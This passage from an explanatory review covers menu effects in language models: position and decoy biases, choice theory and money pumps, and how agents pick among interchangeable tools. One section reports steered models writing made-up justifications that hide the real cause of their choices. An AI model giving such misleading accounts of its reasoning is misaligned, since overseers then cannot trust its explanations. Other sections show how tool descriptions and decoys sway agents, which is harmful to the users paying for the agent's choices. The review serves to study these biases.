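| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the trend is uneven. The smallest model looks worst overall, yet GPT-5.2 had a 21-point gap in Chinese. Gaps of a point or two may be noise. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most models in English, and DeepSeek-V3.2's built-in reasoning mode narrowed it further.

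Order has almost no effect on questions that a model can answer reliably. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared original and shuffled answer orders on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 98% to 99% either way. A position bias could still appear on harder questions, where the models can't reliably identify the correct answer.

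The bias reappears in current models when there is no right answer. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Yazan presented each of the 496 pairs in both orders, with reasoning turned off. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed nearly half of their decisive choices when the options swapped places. Yazan reports no such problem for GPT-5.6 Terra or Gemma 4 31B. Similarly, Wang (2026) found in *Advertising to Agents* that order affected GPT-5.4-nano's tool choices most when the listings gave it no other basis for deciding.

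Some open-ended choices show little position bias. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models spread their picks about evenly over a list of 48 song titles. Whether the bias favors earlier or later options can also change with the subject. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two personal names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two fictional cities only 39% of the time. A correction measured on one kind of menu may therefore be wrong for another, so it is safer to vary the order on the menu being used.

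## What causes menu effects in language models?

Researchers have not established why language models show menu effects. How a model processes its prompt explains why such effects are possible, but not why a decoy helps its target rather than hurting it. There are several competing explanations for this, each with only partial support.

### Why nothing enforces IIA

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. Within a layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens. In most current models, this information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If a menu lists three options, the model processes the first without information from the other two, but its representation of the third can depend on the first two, and its answer can draw on all three. Training may help keep the odds between two options stable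 when the other options change, but the model's design does not guarantee it.

The comparison in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* fits this account. The odds barely changed in the model that scored options independently and changed most in the one that had the whole list in its prompt.

Models built specifically to choose from lists can still be sensitive to the order of the options. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Jev and twelve open models that imitate it by returning a probability for each option. They asked 1,700 exam questions eight times with the options in the same order and eight times with the options in different orders. When the order stayed the same, the twelve imitations picked the same option every time on 92% to 100% of questions. When the order changed, they gave at least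 one wrong answer on 23% to 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

When Song and colleagues reversed the order of the options, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, so its average accuracy hardly changed and hid most of the effect. Four of six ordinary language models kept more of their correct answers than Jev did.

### Splitting an option's utility into parts

Economists have a way to write down any dependence on the menu. Give option j a utility u_j(S) that may vary with the menu S, and let

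P(j|S) = exp(u_j(S)) / Σ exp(u_k(S))

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, a model of human choice, use an established way of splitting this utility into parts:

u_j(S) = v_j(∅) + Σ v_j({k}) + Σ v_j({k, l}) + …

The term v_j(∅) is option j's intrinsic utility, which is the same on every menu. The first sum adds the effect of each other option k on j. The second adds the joint effect of each pair of other options, beyond their separate effects, and the series continues up to the joint effect of all the other options. If every term after the first is zero, the formula reduces to Luce's rule and IIA holds.

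Each of the classic effects corresponds to a sign:

- **Attraction:** v_target({decoy}) > 0. A value of 0.46 produces the earlier split of 60% to 38%.
- **Similarity:** v_j({k}) < 0 when k resembles j. Suppose car, red bus and blue bus all have an intrinsic utility of 0, and each bus lowers the other's utility by ln 2, or 0.69. The car then gets half the choices and each bus a quarter, as the believable commuter would choose.
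- **Compromise:** v_middle({k, l}) > 0 when k and l are the extremes. If three options would otherwise be equal, a value of 0.5 gives the middle one 45% instead of 33%.

The formula describes choices without explaining them. Any set of choice probabilities above zero fits it, because one can simply set u_j(S) to the logarithm of the observed probability. It does show what an experiment can measure. Adding C to a menu of A and B shifts the log-odds of A against B by

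v_A({C}) − v_B({C}) + v_A({B, C}) − v_B({A, C})

The usual comparison of a two-option menu with a three-option menu therefore measures only the sum of four terms. The same shift toward a middle option could occur because both extremes are present or because one extreme alone hurts the middle option's rival. Even testing every menu of two or three of these options gives only five independent probabilities, while the decomposition has twelve terms, so researchers have to add assumptions before they can estimate the terms.

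Zhang and colleagues add such a restriction in their own network, where each layer raises the highest possible order of interaction by one. They note that models built on standard attention mix all orders of interaction together. The decomposition also assumes that list order does not matter, so anyone applying it to a language model must first average over orderings of the list. Khan and colleagues found that choices between pairs predicted the probabilities on Laya's long menus badly, and the extra terms may be one reason.

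### Four candidate explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human choices in the training text | Effects run in the human direction and are strongest on familiar kinds of menu |
| Bias added by instruction tuning | Base models show little effect, and models tuned on the same data show similar patterns |
| Relative valuation, which scores an option by how it compares with its neighbours | Effects grow when the prompt spells out comparisons and shrink when the model first estimates each option's value |
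| Learned deference to cues that usually help | Effects are strongest for defaults and recommendations, and weaken when the model has reason to doubt the cue |

These explanations can all be true at once. For example, a model might learn to judge each option relative to the others by imitating people, and tuning might then strengthen that tendency.

### Copying reported choices

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested imitation in two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two were equal in value but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or the other and a sure amount in a single currency.

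When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of runs followed the human preference, taking the sure amount in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was only 5, 17% of runs still followed this pattern, even though taking the sure amount halved the payoff.

In a second version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That doesn't show which currency they like, since anyone indifferent between the currencies would take the larger amount. The models copied the supposed preference about as strongly as before. But the prompt also included the claim that people "tend to treat them differently", which gives the reader a reason to look for a preference.

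The models also copied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. After reading about a fictitious experiment in which people either turned down or accepted bets with similar gains and losses, the models chose in the same direction as the participants. The size of the experiment, 43 participants or 10,583, made no detectable difference.

In another test, GPT-4o read the abstract of a real review that reported strong loss aversion and described it as a bias. The model then weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.09 times when it read nothing. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for models. This test only weakly supports that idea, because the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided. A model that follows this instruction has little to base its answer on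 except the reported human behaviour.

All of these experiments put the human choices in the prompt. They show that models readily copy behaviour described there, but not that training text produces a decoy effect. Imitation also doesn't easily explain some of the decoy results. Digital twins showed no attraction effect on menus that produced one in the people they imitated, and several models favoured different decoys from those that work best on people. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on text that includes descriptions of decoy experiments and one on the same text with those descriptions removed.

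### The same choices for different reasons

Imitation could reproduce what people choose without reproducing how they choose. Sun and colleagues tested for this difference in their comparison of standard and premium products, which used about 140,000 questions and a theory of how context affects human shoppers. In the theory, a shopper values a product at

u = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

Context leads the shopper to recognise the purchase as a familiar kind, either hedonic (for pleasure) or functional (for a practical purpose), and that category then sets the weights. A hedonic purchase raises α_Q relative to α_P, so the same jar of jam seems more worth its price in a farm shop than in a convenience store.

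Five pairs of cues, tested across 100 products, each contrasted pleasure with practicality. The pairs varied the reason for buying, the kind of shop, the source of the money, the justification and the shopper's focus. Calling the purchase a treat rather than an ordinary one had the largest effect, raising the premium share by 248%. Paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account had the smallest, raising it by 36%.

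Sun and colleagues estimated the weights by varying the price and quality of the premium version and measuring how much the odds changed. They could do this for ten of the 12 models, giving 50 combinations of model and cue pair. Hedonic cues should make a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality.

| Change under hedonic cues | Share of model-cue combinations |
|---|---|
| Both sensitivities changed as in people | 26% |
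| Only one did | 62% |
| Neither did | 12% |

If each sensitivity rose or fell at random, both would change in the same direction as people's 25% of the time. The models matched people on both sensitivities about as often as chance would predict, even though every model's choices shifted in the human direction. No model matched the theory for all five cue pairs. Six of the ten models matched it for the cues about the kind of shop, the most for any pair, and none matched it for the cues about the reason for buying.

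The choices still responded to price and quality in the expected directions. Doubling the premium version's relative price lowered its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised its share by 44 points.

The evidence was better for the first step, recognising the kind of purchase. In the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, the premium share on a neutral question was 74% after eight examples with hedonic cues and 49% after eight with functional cues. Cues also had more effect on products that fall between the two categories than on obvious necessities or luxuries. Another explanation, which Sun and colleagues raise more generally, is that models infer the user's tastes from context.

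The study varied the situation and not the menu, but its method would easily work for menus too. An experimenter could vary the target's price with and without a decoy to see whether the decoy changes the weight on price or adds to the target's utility. Cues moved the log-odds most when the model was unsure without them, and the same probably holds for decoys. If so, decoys may change probabilities most when the model is nearly indifferent, and by more than a fixed shift in log-odds would. No one appears to have tested this.

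### Does tuning add the bias or bring it out?

The 2023 shopping experiment suggested that instruction tuning adds bias, but position bias in the base models made the comparison unreliable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) ran a better test by swapping the tuning data. The researchers tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, using three random seeds for each pairing of model and data. They then scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases.

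Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same base model had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main cause. On a standard measure of how well the models form groups, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. The pattern was similar in tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

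They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. But a score of 0.10 is low and means the groups overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in both architecture and training text, so the experiment cannot show which of these matters.

Tuning still had large effects. One test measured how readily a model accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable. Neither base model showed much of this bias, but the original tuned versions scored +0.50 for T5 and −0.32 for OLMo. After the swap, most T5 models still had positive scores and most OLMo models still had negative ones. So it seems that tuning can bring out a bias whose direction the base model already determines. The 32 biases tested included a preference for the status quo but not the decoy effect, and all these models are small and old.

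### Valuing options relative to their neighbours

A target looks clearly better than its decoy, so a model that scores options by comparing them with neighbouring options should favour the target. The experiments on this idea studied slot machines rather than decoys, and all used models from before 2025.

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested models with eight slot machines in fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. A model saw five rounds of each pair, including what the unchosen machine would have paid. It then chose between machines from different pairs, with the full record of those rounds still in its prompt.

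When choosing between an 18-dollar machine that had been the better of its pair and a 21-dollar machine that had been the worse of its pair, GPT-4 Turbo picked the 21-dollar machine only 17% of the time. Its preference for past winners faded when more money was at stake, and it chose the 33-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one 90% of the time. Llama 2 70B showed at most a weak bias.

Changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-4 Turbo:

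| Prompt | Chose 21 dollars over 18 |
|---|---|
| Plain record of payouts | 17% |
| Each line also states how much more or less the other machine paid | 3% |
| Model rates its feelings about each machine first | 30% |
| Model estimates each machine's payout first | 97% |

Listing each payout on a separate line, without the round numbers that linked pairs, also nearly removed the bias in GPT-4 Turbo. Every version of the prompt gave the model all the numbers it needed, so the bias depended on which comparisons the prompt made easy.

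A follow-up the same year, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, extended this work to five games and four models. Stating the comparisons raised accuracy within the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on new pairings from 77% to 73%, so relative values helped only while the menu stayed the same.

The follow-up also tested Gemma 7B without any tuning. When the prompt stated comparisons, the model chose machines with the higher relative value 91% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a player who always maximised payouts. With the plain record, its rate was 61%, which shows no bias by this measure. Stating the comparisons also raised the share of units in the model's final layer that tracked relative value from 3% to 72%. Hayes and colleagues present this as evidence that the bias can arise without tuning, but the results support that only for the prompt that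 stated the comparisons.

These results concern how past menus influence a later choice. The same process could plausibly make a decoy work within a single menu, but this is untested. An easy test would be to ask a model to value each option before comparing them.

### Deference, and what happens inside the model

Defaults and suggestions in real prompts are usually there for a reason, so a model that learned to follow them would normally do well. This would explain why models accepted the honest default in the basket game studied by Cherep and colleagues, and why some also followed random suggestions that lowered their scores. It also fits the fall in copying from 37.5% to 17% when copying halved the payoff. But no one has shown that training taught the models to defer in this way. Showing that would require training models on defaults of differing reliability and comparing the results.

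There is more direct evidence about a related default, an agent's tendency to use a tool at all. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases at one layer. Adding this average difference to the activity on "discuss" prompts produced a tool call every time, and subtracting it from the activity on "write" prompts stopped every call.

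Gong and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. With the full prompt, the chance of a tool call was 85% for a neutral request and 0.4% for a request to analyse. With only the template that shows how to format a call, the chance was over 99% for both requests. Without the template, it was practically zero. They conclude that the template makes the model call a tool by default, and that a word like "discuss" suppresses this default. Part of the template's effect may have a simpler explanation, since a model that has not seen the format is unlikely to begin its answer with the marker for a tool call.

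The same pattern of suppression appeared in all seven models tested. In long customer-service tasks with 16 to 43 tools, the intervention was weaker but still triggered tool calls in 70% of the cases where Qwen3-8B had answered in text.

A model's decision about whether to call a tool may also be detectable before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that did not, the classifiers gave the tool-call case the higher score more than 90% of the time. That alone does not prove the models had already decided, because the prompt often makes it obvious whether a suitable tool is on the list, and a classifier could pick up on that.

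Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also shifted the activity toward calling or not calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, while a shift in an unrelated direction reversed none. The written reasoning often contained a made-up justification. For example, when Qwen3-4B was asked to play a song but had only a volume control available, it normally explained that it could not. After the shift, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

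They applied the shift throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so the reversals do not show that the early signal alone determines the choice. The reversals do show that an agent's explanation of its choice can leave out the real cause, so someone looking for menu effects should compare choices across menus and not rely on the agent's explanations. Both studies concern whether to call a tool, and neither traces how a model picks one tool over another.

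### When do scale and reasoning help?

If menu effects came from limited ability, larger models and longer reasoning should reduce them everywhere. The results so far are mixed.

| Choice | Larger models | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the basket game | GPT-5 was close to people, while GPT-5 Mini accepted 99% | GPT-5 accepted fewer defaults |
| Standard or premium product | The larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to cues, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as the 4B version | No reduction in Qwen 3, and an increase in the 8B and 14B versions |
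| Right answer in a long list | GPT-5.4 did much better than small models but still declined | Accuracy still fell as lists grew |

One explanation is that reasoning helps when a model can calculate what the cue stands in for. A player in the basket game can work out what a basket is worth, and estimating the slot machines' average payouts removed the bias. A model choosing between two kitchen knives has no such calculation to make, and the sentence about the shopper is relevant, so further thought may give it more weight. The grocery agents also fit this explanation, since reasoning weakened the effect of preselected products but not of the customer satisfaction label.

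The long-list results fit this explanation less well, because every question had a right answer. But Lin and colleagues tested reasoning on long lists only with small models, which may be unable to use reasoning to recover an option they have lost track of.

The explanation is untested, and differences between the models could account for much of the pattern. Reasoning helped most in large commercial models such as GPT-5, whereas the product study compared reasoning with no reasoning only in Qwen 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash used reasoning in that study and were on average more sensitive to the cues than the largest Qwen 3 model, but the study did not also run them without reasoning. A cleaner test would give one model the same decoy menus at several levels of reasoning, with and without a stated formula for what each option is worth to the user. If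 reasoning helps by letting the model calculate, more of it should shrink the decoy effect mainly on the menus with the formula.

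## When is it a mistake to let the menu change the choice?

Letting the menu change a choice is a mistake when the change in the menu carries no information about the options or about what the chooser wants, and the chooser has no other reason to care about it. Economists have tried to define consistent choice without considering the chooser's reasons. Their standard condition rules out the decoy effect, but also some sensible choices.

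### Property alpha

Someone who chooses an option from a large menu should still choose it after losing some of the other options. Economists call this condition property alpha. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, write c(S) for the option that a person chooses from menu S. If every option in S is also in a larger menu T, property alpha requires:

if c(T) is in S, then c(S) = c(T)

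The transcription agent breaks this condition. It chose B from the longer menu, so it should also have chosen B when C was missing, but it chose A.

For a chooser who always makes the same choice from a given menu, property alpha is the same as regularity. Every probability is then 0 or 1, so regularity means that an option chosen from the long menu must also be chosen from the short one if it is still available, which is property alpha.

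Property alpha is also equivalent to having a fixed ranking. A person who always picks the highest-ranked option satisfies it, because the best option on a long menu is still the best on any shorter menu that includes it. Conversely, if a person satisfies it, an observer can recover their ranking by noting what they choose from the full menu, removing that option, and repeating. With three options there are 24 possible patterns of choice, and only six fit a ranking.

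Many people break the condition. Osborne and Rubinstein had about 1,300 people choose between a camera with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels and another with a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels. The second camera won 52% of choices. Its share was 68% when the menu included a third camera that was worse than the second on both measures, with a rating of 8.1 and 7 megapixels. A rise that large means that at least 16 in every 100 people choose differently when the third camera is added.

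### The diner and the guest

In 1957, Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. The waiter offers salmon for $2.50 or steak for $4.00, and the diner orders salmon. The waiter comes back to say that fried snails and frog's legs are also available, at $4.50 each. The diner hates both but changes the order to steak.

The diner breaks property alpha by picking steak from four dishes but salmon when only salmon and steak are offered. Both choices are sensible, because the diner believes that only a good kitchen would serve snails and frog's legs and that a poor one would ruin a steak. The longer menu is therefore evidence that the steak is good. Osborne and Rubinstein show that one ranking explains both orders if high-quality and low-quality steak count as different dishes. The diner likes high-quality steak best, then salmon, then low-quality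 steak, with snails and frog's legs at the bottom.

The economist Amartya Sen described a party guest who takes a pear from a tray holding several pears and one apple, but who would have taken an apple if there had been two. The guest chooses differently because they think it rude to take the last fruit of its kind, not because the second apple is evidence about how the first one tastes. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that such a guest can have one unchanging goal that covers both eating an apple and not looking greedy.

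Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate the two cases by asking whether we can describe what the chooser cares about without mentioning the menu. The diner wants a good steak, and the other dishes affect only what the diner knows. But we can't state the guest's rule without mentioning what else is on the tray.

Sen gives another example like the diner's. A woman would rather have coffee with a man she has just met than go home. When he adds that they could also smoke marijuana together, she goes home, because she has learned something about him.

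### What counts as the same option?

Someone could defend the transcription agent as Osborne and Rubinstein defend the diner, by treating "B with C on the list" and "B without C on the list" as different options. But this defence works for any chooser. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that if each option's description includes the whole menu, no pattern of choices can break property alpha. They prefer to distinguish two choices of the same option only when the choices differ in some feature that matters to the chooser.

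In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson adds a limit on which features may matter by proposing that two outcomes count as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences need not be circular. Staying at home to avoid the mountains is cowardly and staying at home instead of visiting Rome is not, so a person who cares about cowardice can reasonably treat them as different outcomes.

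The transcription agent has no comparable reason to let the menu change its choice, because service B produces the same transcript at the same price whether or not C is on the list.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as goals, values or norms. Redescribing the options does not avoid this problem, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge. We have to know what the chooser cares about before we can decide which features belong in the description.

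### Defaults as implied advice

Property alpha covers only adding and removing options, so it doesn't determine whether a chooser should respond to a default. But a default can be evidence, as the snails were for the diner. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) asked people to imagine being policymakers who had to set a default for organ donation. Those who were willing to be donors were more likely to make donation the default. People also inferred that policymakers who had chosen this default were probably donors and thought others should be too.

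*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* later repeated and extended this work in a pre-registered experiment with 602 Americans, and reached the conclusion in its title. In *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue that default effects are therefore at least partly rational, because the people who set defaults tend to choose them in ways that convey useful information.

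Defaults do not always carry advice, though. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes an experiment by Margaret Neale and three colleagues that tested whether people trying to influence others use defaults. The researchers expected them to, but they often did not. So a person who reads a default as a recommendation may be mistaken, because nobody may have intended one.

### Charging an agent for its inconsistency

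A well-known argument against breaking property alpha is that it lets other people take your money. Osborne and Rubinstein give a method for doing this to any chooser who breaks the property. Suppose an agent picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. It holds y and will pay $1 to swap for an option it prefers.

1. The exploiter offers x in exchange for y. The menu is {x, y}, so the agent pays $1 and takes x.
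2. The exploiter adds z and offers either y or z in exchange for x. The menu is {x, y, z}, so the agent pays $1 and takes y.
3. The exploiter withdraws z and starts again.

The agent ends each round holding y, as it began, but $2 poorer. Economists and philosophers call such a scheme a money pump.

The scheme works only if the agent will pay to get the option it prefers. An agent that is almost indifferent might pick x for free but refuse to pay a dollar for it. Gustafsson replies that anyone who truly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, and so will always pay a small enough fee.

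For a menu effect to be a mistake, the effect of z must also disappear when z is removed. The diner does not meet this condition, because he still knows that the kitchen is good after the waiter crosses out the snails, and so he keeps the steak. The guest does not meet it either, because someone who took an apple when there were two has not been rude if the other one is then taken away.

The scheme is also less damaging when choices are partly random, as they often are in language models. Suppose an agent picks the target and the competitor equally often without a decoy, but picks the target 60% of the time and the competitor 38% when a decoy is present. It ignores the fee when choosing, and pays whenever its new pick differs from what it holds. An exploiter who repeats the two-option menu collects a fee on 50% of offers. Alternately adding and removing the decoy raises this to only 51%,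 so nearly all the loss comes from randomness in the agent's choices.

### Does foresight prevent the loss?

Osborne and Rubinstein note that their method depends on the victim not noticing it. An agent that knows the exploiter's plan can work backwards from the end. Suppose there will be only one round. The agent knows that if it takes x now, it will pay to go back to y when z appears, and end up with y and $2 less. It therefore refuses the first swap and keeps y without losing any money.

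Philosophers have replied with pumps that work on agents with foresight, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) did in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. One version in *Money-Pump Arguments* is aimed at an agent that prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The agent holds a, and it receives up to three offers:

1. It can pay a small fee to keep a and end the game.
2. If it refuses, it can swap a for b and end the game.
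3. If it refuses again, it can swap a for c.

The agent would accept c at the last step. Knowing this, it would accept b at the second step, because it prefers b to c. The first offer therefore amounts to a choice between a minus the fee and b. The agent prefers a to b by more than the fee, so it pays the fee for a, which it already had.

A decoy need not create a circle of this kind, because the transcription agent may rank the three services consistently when it sees them in pairs. But a similar trap still catches it. Suppose it has a booking with service A and knows that it will soon see a list of all three services. It predicts that it will then switch to B. For now it is comparing only A and B, and it prefers A, so it pays a dollar to lock in A and skip the list. It could have kept A for free by ignoring C. (The trap fails if merely expecting to see C is enough to make the agent prefer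 B.)

An agent that could stick to a plan to keep A would escape, but Gustafsson argues that such resolve is a poor defence in general.

None of this shows that every breach of property alpha is a mistake. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, proved that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be safe from money pumps. But an agent that spends someone else's money needs more than safety from money pumps, because buying the wrong service once harms the user even if nobody charges a fee for switching.

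### A test for an agent that chooses for a user

An agent acts on a user's behalf, so the outside standard that Sen asked for is what the user wants. This suggests two questions to ask when a change in the menu shifts the agent's choice. Does the change give information about the options or about what the user wants? Would the user endorse the new choice if they knew how the menu came to change?

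The first question is enough to justify the diner's switch to steak, so an agent ordering for the diner should switch too. The guest's choice depends on the second question, so an agent picking fruit for a user should leave the last apple only if the user shares the guest's manners. The second question also matters when the menu provides some information, because a weak hint may not justify a large shift.

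Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes the first question more exact:

new odds that an option is good = old odds × P(menu | option is good) / P(menu | option is bad)

Suppose the diner starts with odds of 1:2 (33%) that the steak is good. If half of all good kitchens serve snails and only 5% of other kitchens do, the likelihood ratio is 10. Seeing snails on the menu then raises the odds to 5:1 (83%), which could easily justify the extra $1.50.

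If a program generates the decoy, service C, at random, C is equally likely to appear whether B is good or bad. The ratio is 1, so the agent has learned nothing and switching from A to B is an error. Knowing that B beats C doesn't help anyone compare B with A. The random suggestions in the basket game were similar, except that each also revealed the contents of one cell.

If service C were real and typical of what $12 buys, it would show that B is unusually accurate for its price, which could help a user who had no idea whether 88% was good.

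The test shows that the agent made a mistake somewhere, but not which of its two choices was wrong. If the user needs a transcript for a court case, the mistake was probably choosing B. If the user is a student with $15 to spend, the mistake was choosing A, and the decoy happened to push the agent towards the better choice.

A default set by the user is direct evidence of what the user wants, so an agent should usually follow it. But the user set it with some situation in mind. Someone who made a cheap transcription service the default for voice notes probably would not want it for a court hearing, and in that case the agent should switch or ask. A factory setting the user never looked at is much weaker evidence, even though it may appear in the same place on the user's account.

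A default set by a seller is mainly evidence of what the seller wants to sell. If a seller preselects the premium plan for everyone, the ratio is 1 and the agent should ignore the preselection. If the seller tends to preselect plans that buyers would not choose for themselves, the ratio is below 1 and the preselection counts against the plan. The ratio can be above 1, for instance when a shop preselects the cable that fits the printer in the basket.

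An agent often can't tell which kind of seller it is dealing with. In that case, it can compare the options as if none were preselected. The user loses little if the seller's suggestion was good, since a good option will often win that comparison anyway.

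## How do agents choose among tools that do the same job?

Agents rarely divide their choices evenly among tools that do the same job. They either pick whichever tool is listed first or settle on a favourite, and the favourite depends heavily on how its provider describes it. Uneven choices are not always a fault, because tools that look interchangeable can differ a lot in quality.

### From registry to tool call

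Many providers publish their tools in registries, which are directories where each provider writes its own listing. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A typical choice has four steps:

1. A registry holds hundreds or thousands of tools.
2. A search step compares the request with the listings and keeps the closest few.
3. Software copies the tool descriptions of that shortlist into the model's prompt.
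4. The model picks one tool and writes the tool call.

Menu effects can enter at step 2, before the model is involved. Suppose the shortlist has room for only two tools, currently A and B, and someone publishes a slightly worse copy of A. If the copy ranks above B, B drops off the shortlist and the agent picks A every time. A's share rises because a worse tool joined the registry, which looks like an attraction effect, but the model never compared A with B. Repantis and colleagues found that the length of the shortlist also matters.

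In steps 3 and 4, the order and wording of the listings can each affect which tool an agent chooses, even when the tools work identically. Listings vary widely even among tools with the same name. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found 169 tools named "send_email" across five registries, with 78 different sets of parameters.

### Ten groups of five tools

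The main study of this choice is *BIASBUSTERS*, by Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025). They sorted real tools from the marketplace RapidAPI into ten groups of five that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that all five tools could handle. Each model received every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once. Each time, the model wrote brief reasoning and then called at most one tool.

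They measured bias as half the summed distance from equal shares. If tool i receives a share P_i of the choices and there are K tools,

bias = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|

Suppose five tools get 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the choices. Equal shares would be 20% each, and the actual shares differ from that by 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is half the sum of these differences, or 0.4, which means 40% of the choices would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal. The highest possible score with five tools is 0.8, when one tool gets every choice.

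Blankenstein and colleagues applied the same formula to positions on the list. The table shows averages over the ten groups.

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards particular positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
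| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Random variation over 500 runs would produce a score of only about 0.04, so all seven models were clearly biased in both ways.

Most groups of tools showed either strong bias toward particular tools and weak bias toward positions, or the reverse. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely on position when no tool stands out. That is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from how the scores are calculated. A model that always picks the same tool scores 0.8 for tool bias and 0 for position bias, because rotation puts that tool in every position equally often, while a model that always picks whichever tool is listed first scores the reverse.

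Li and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested five models from 2026 with reasoning off or at its minimum. When two order-placing tools differed only in name, all five models picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those five, picked the second tool 79% of the time when Wang gave it pairs of tools with identical neutral descriptions.

Five of the seven models in the table mostly favoured the same tools; the exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and ToolLLaMA. If one model rarely chooses a provider's tools, other models will therefore often rarely choose them too. Among the geocoding tools, which convert addresses into coordinates, some were chosen up to ten times as often as others.

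### What makes a tool the favourite?

Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of the tool listings with random text and measured how many choices shifted. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling every tool's description and parameter descriptions shifted 45% of choices, while scrambling only the description of the tool chosen most often shifted 42%. Changing names had smaller and less predictable effects, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the smallest effect. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern with smaller shifts.

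Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools keeps every listing readable. This makes it a fairer test than using gibberish descriptions, which give an agent good reason to avoid a tool. The swap moved 34% of Gemini's choices on average. It reversed the two tools' positions in one group but changed very little in another.

Scrambling the tools' descriptions and parameter descriptions raised Gemini's bias towards particular tools from 0.37 to over 0.42, so its choices must depend partly on something other than the meaning of that text. The best predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but it was a weak one. Together with six other features, it explained 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and 39% in ToolLLaMA's.

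Familiarity from training may be another cause. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one provider's language-identification tool. The tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and ended at 12.8%, still below an equal share of 20%. They compared the model only with its own earlier state, so further training on any text could have caused some of the change.

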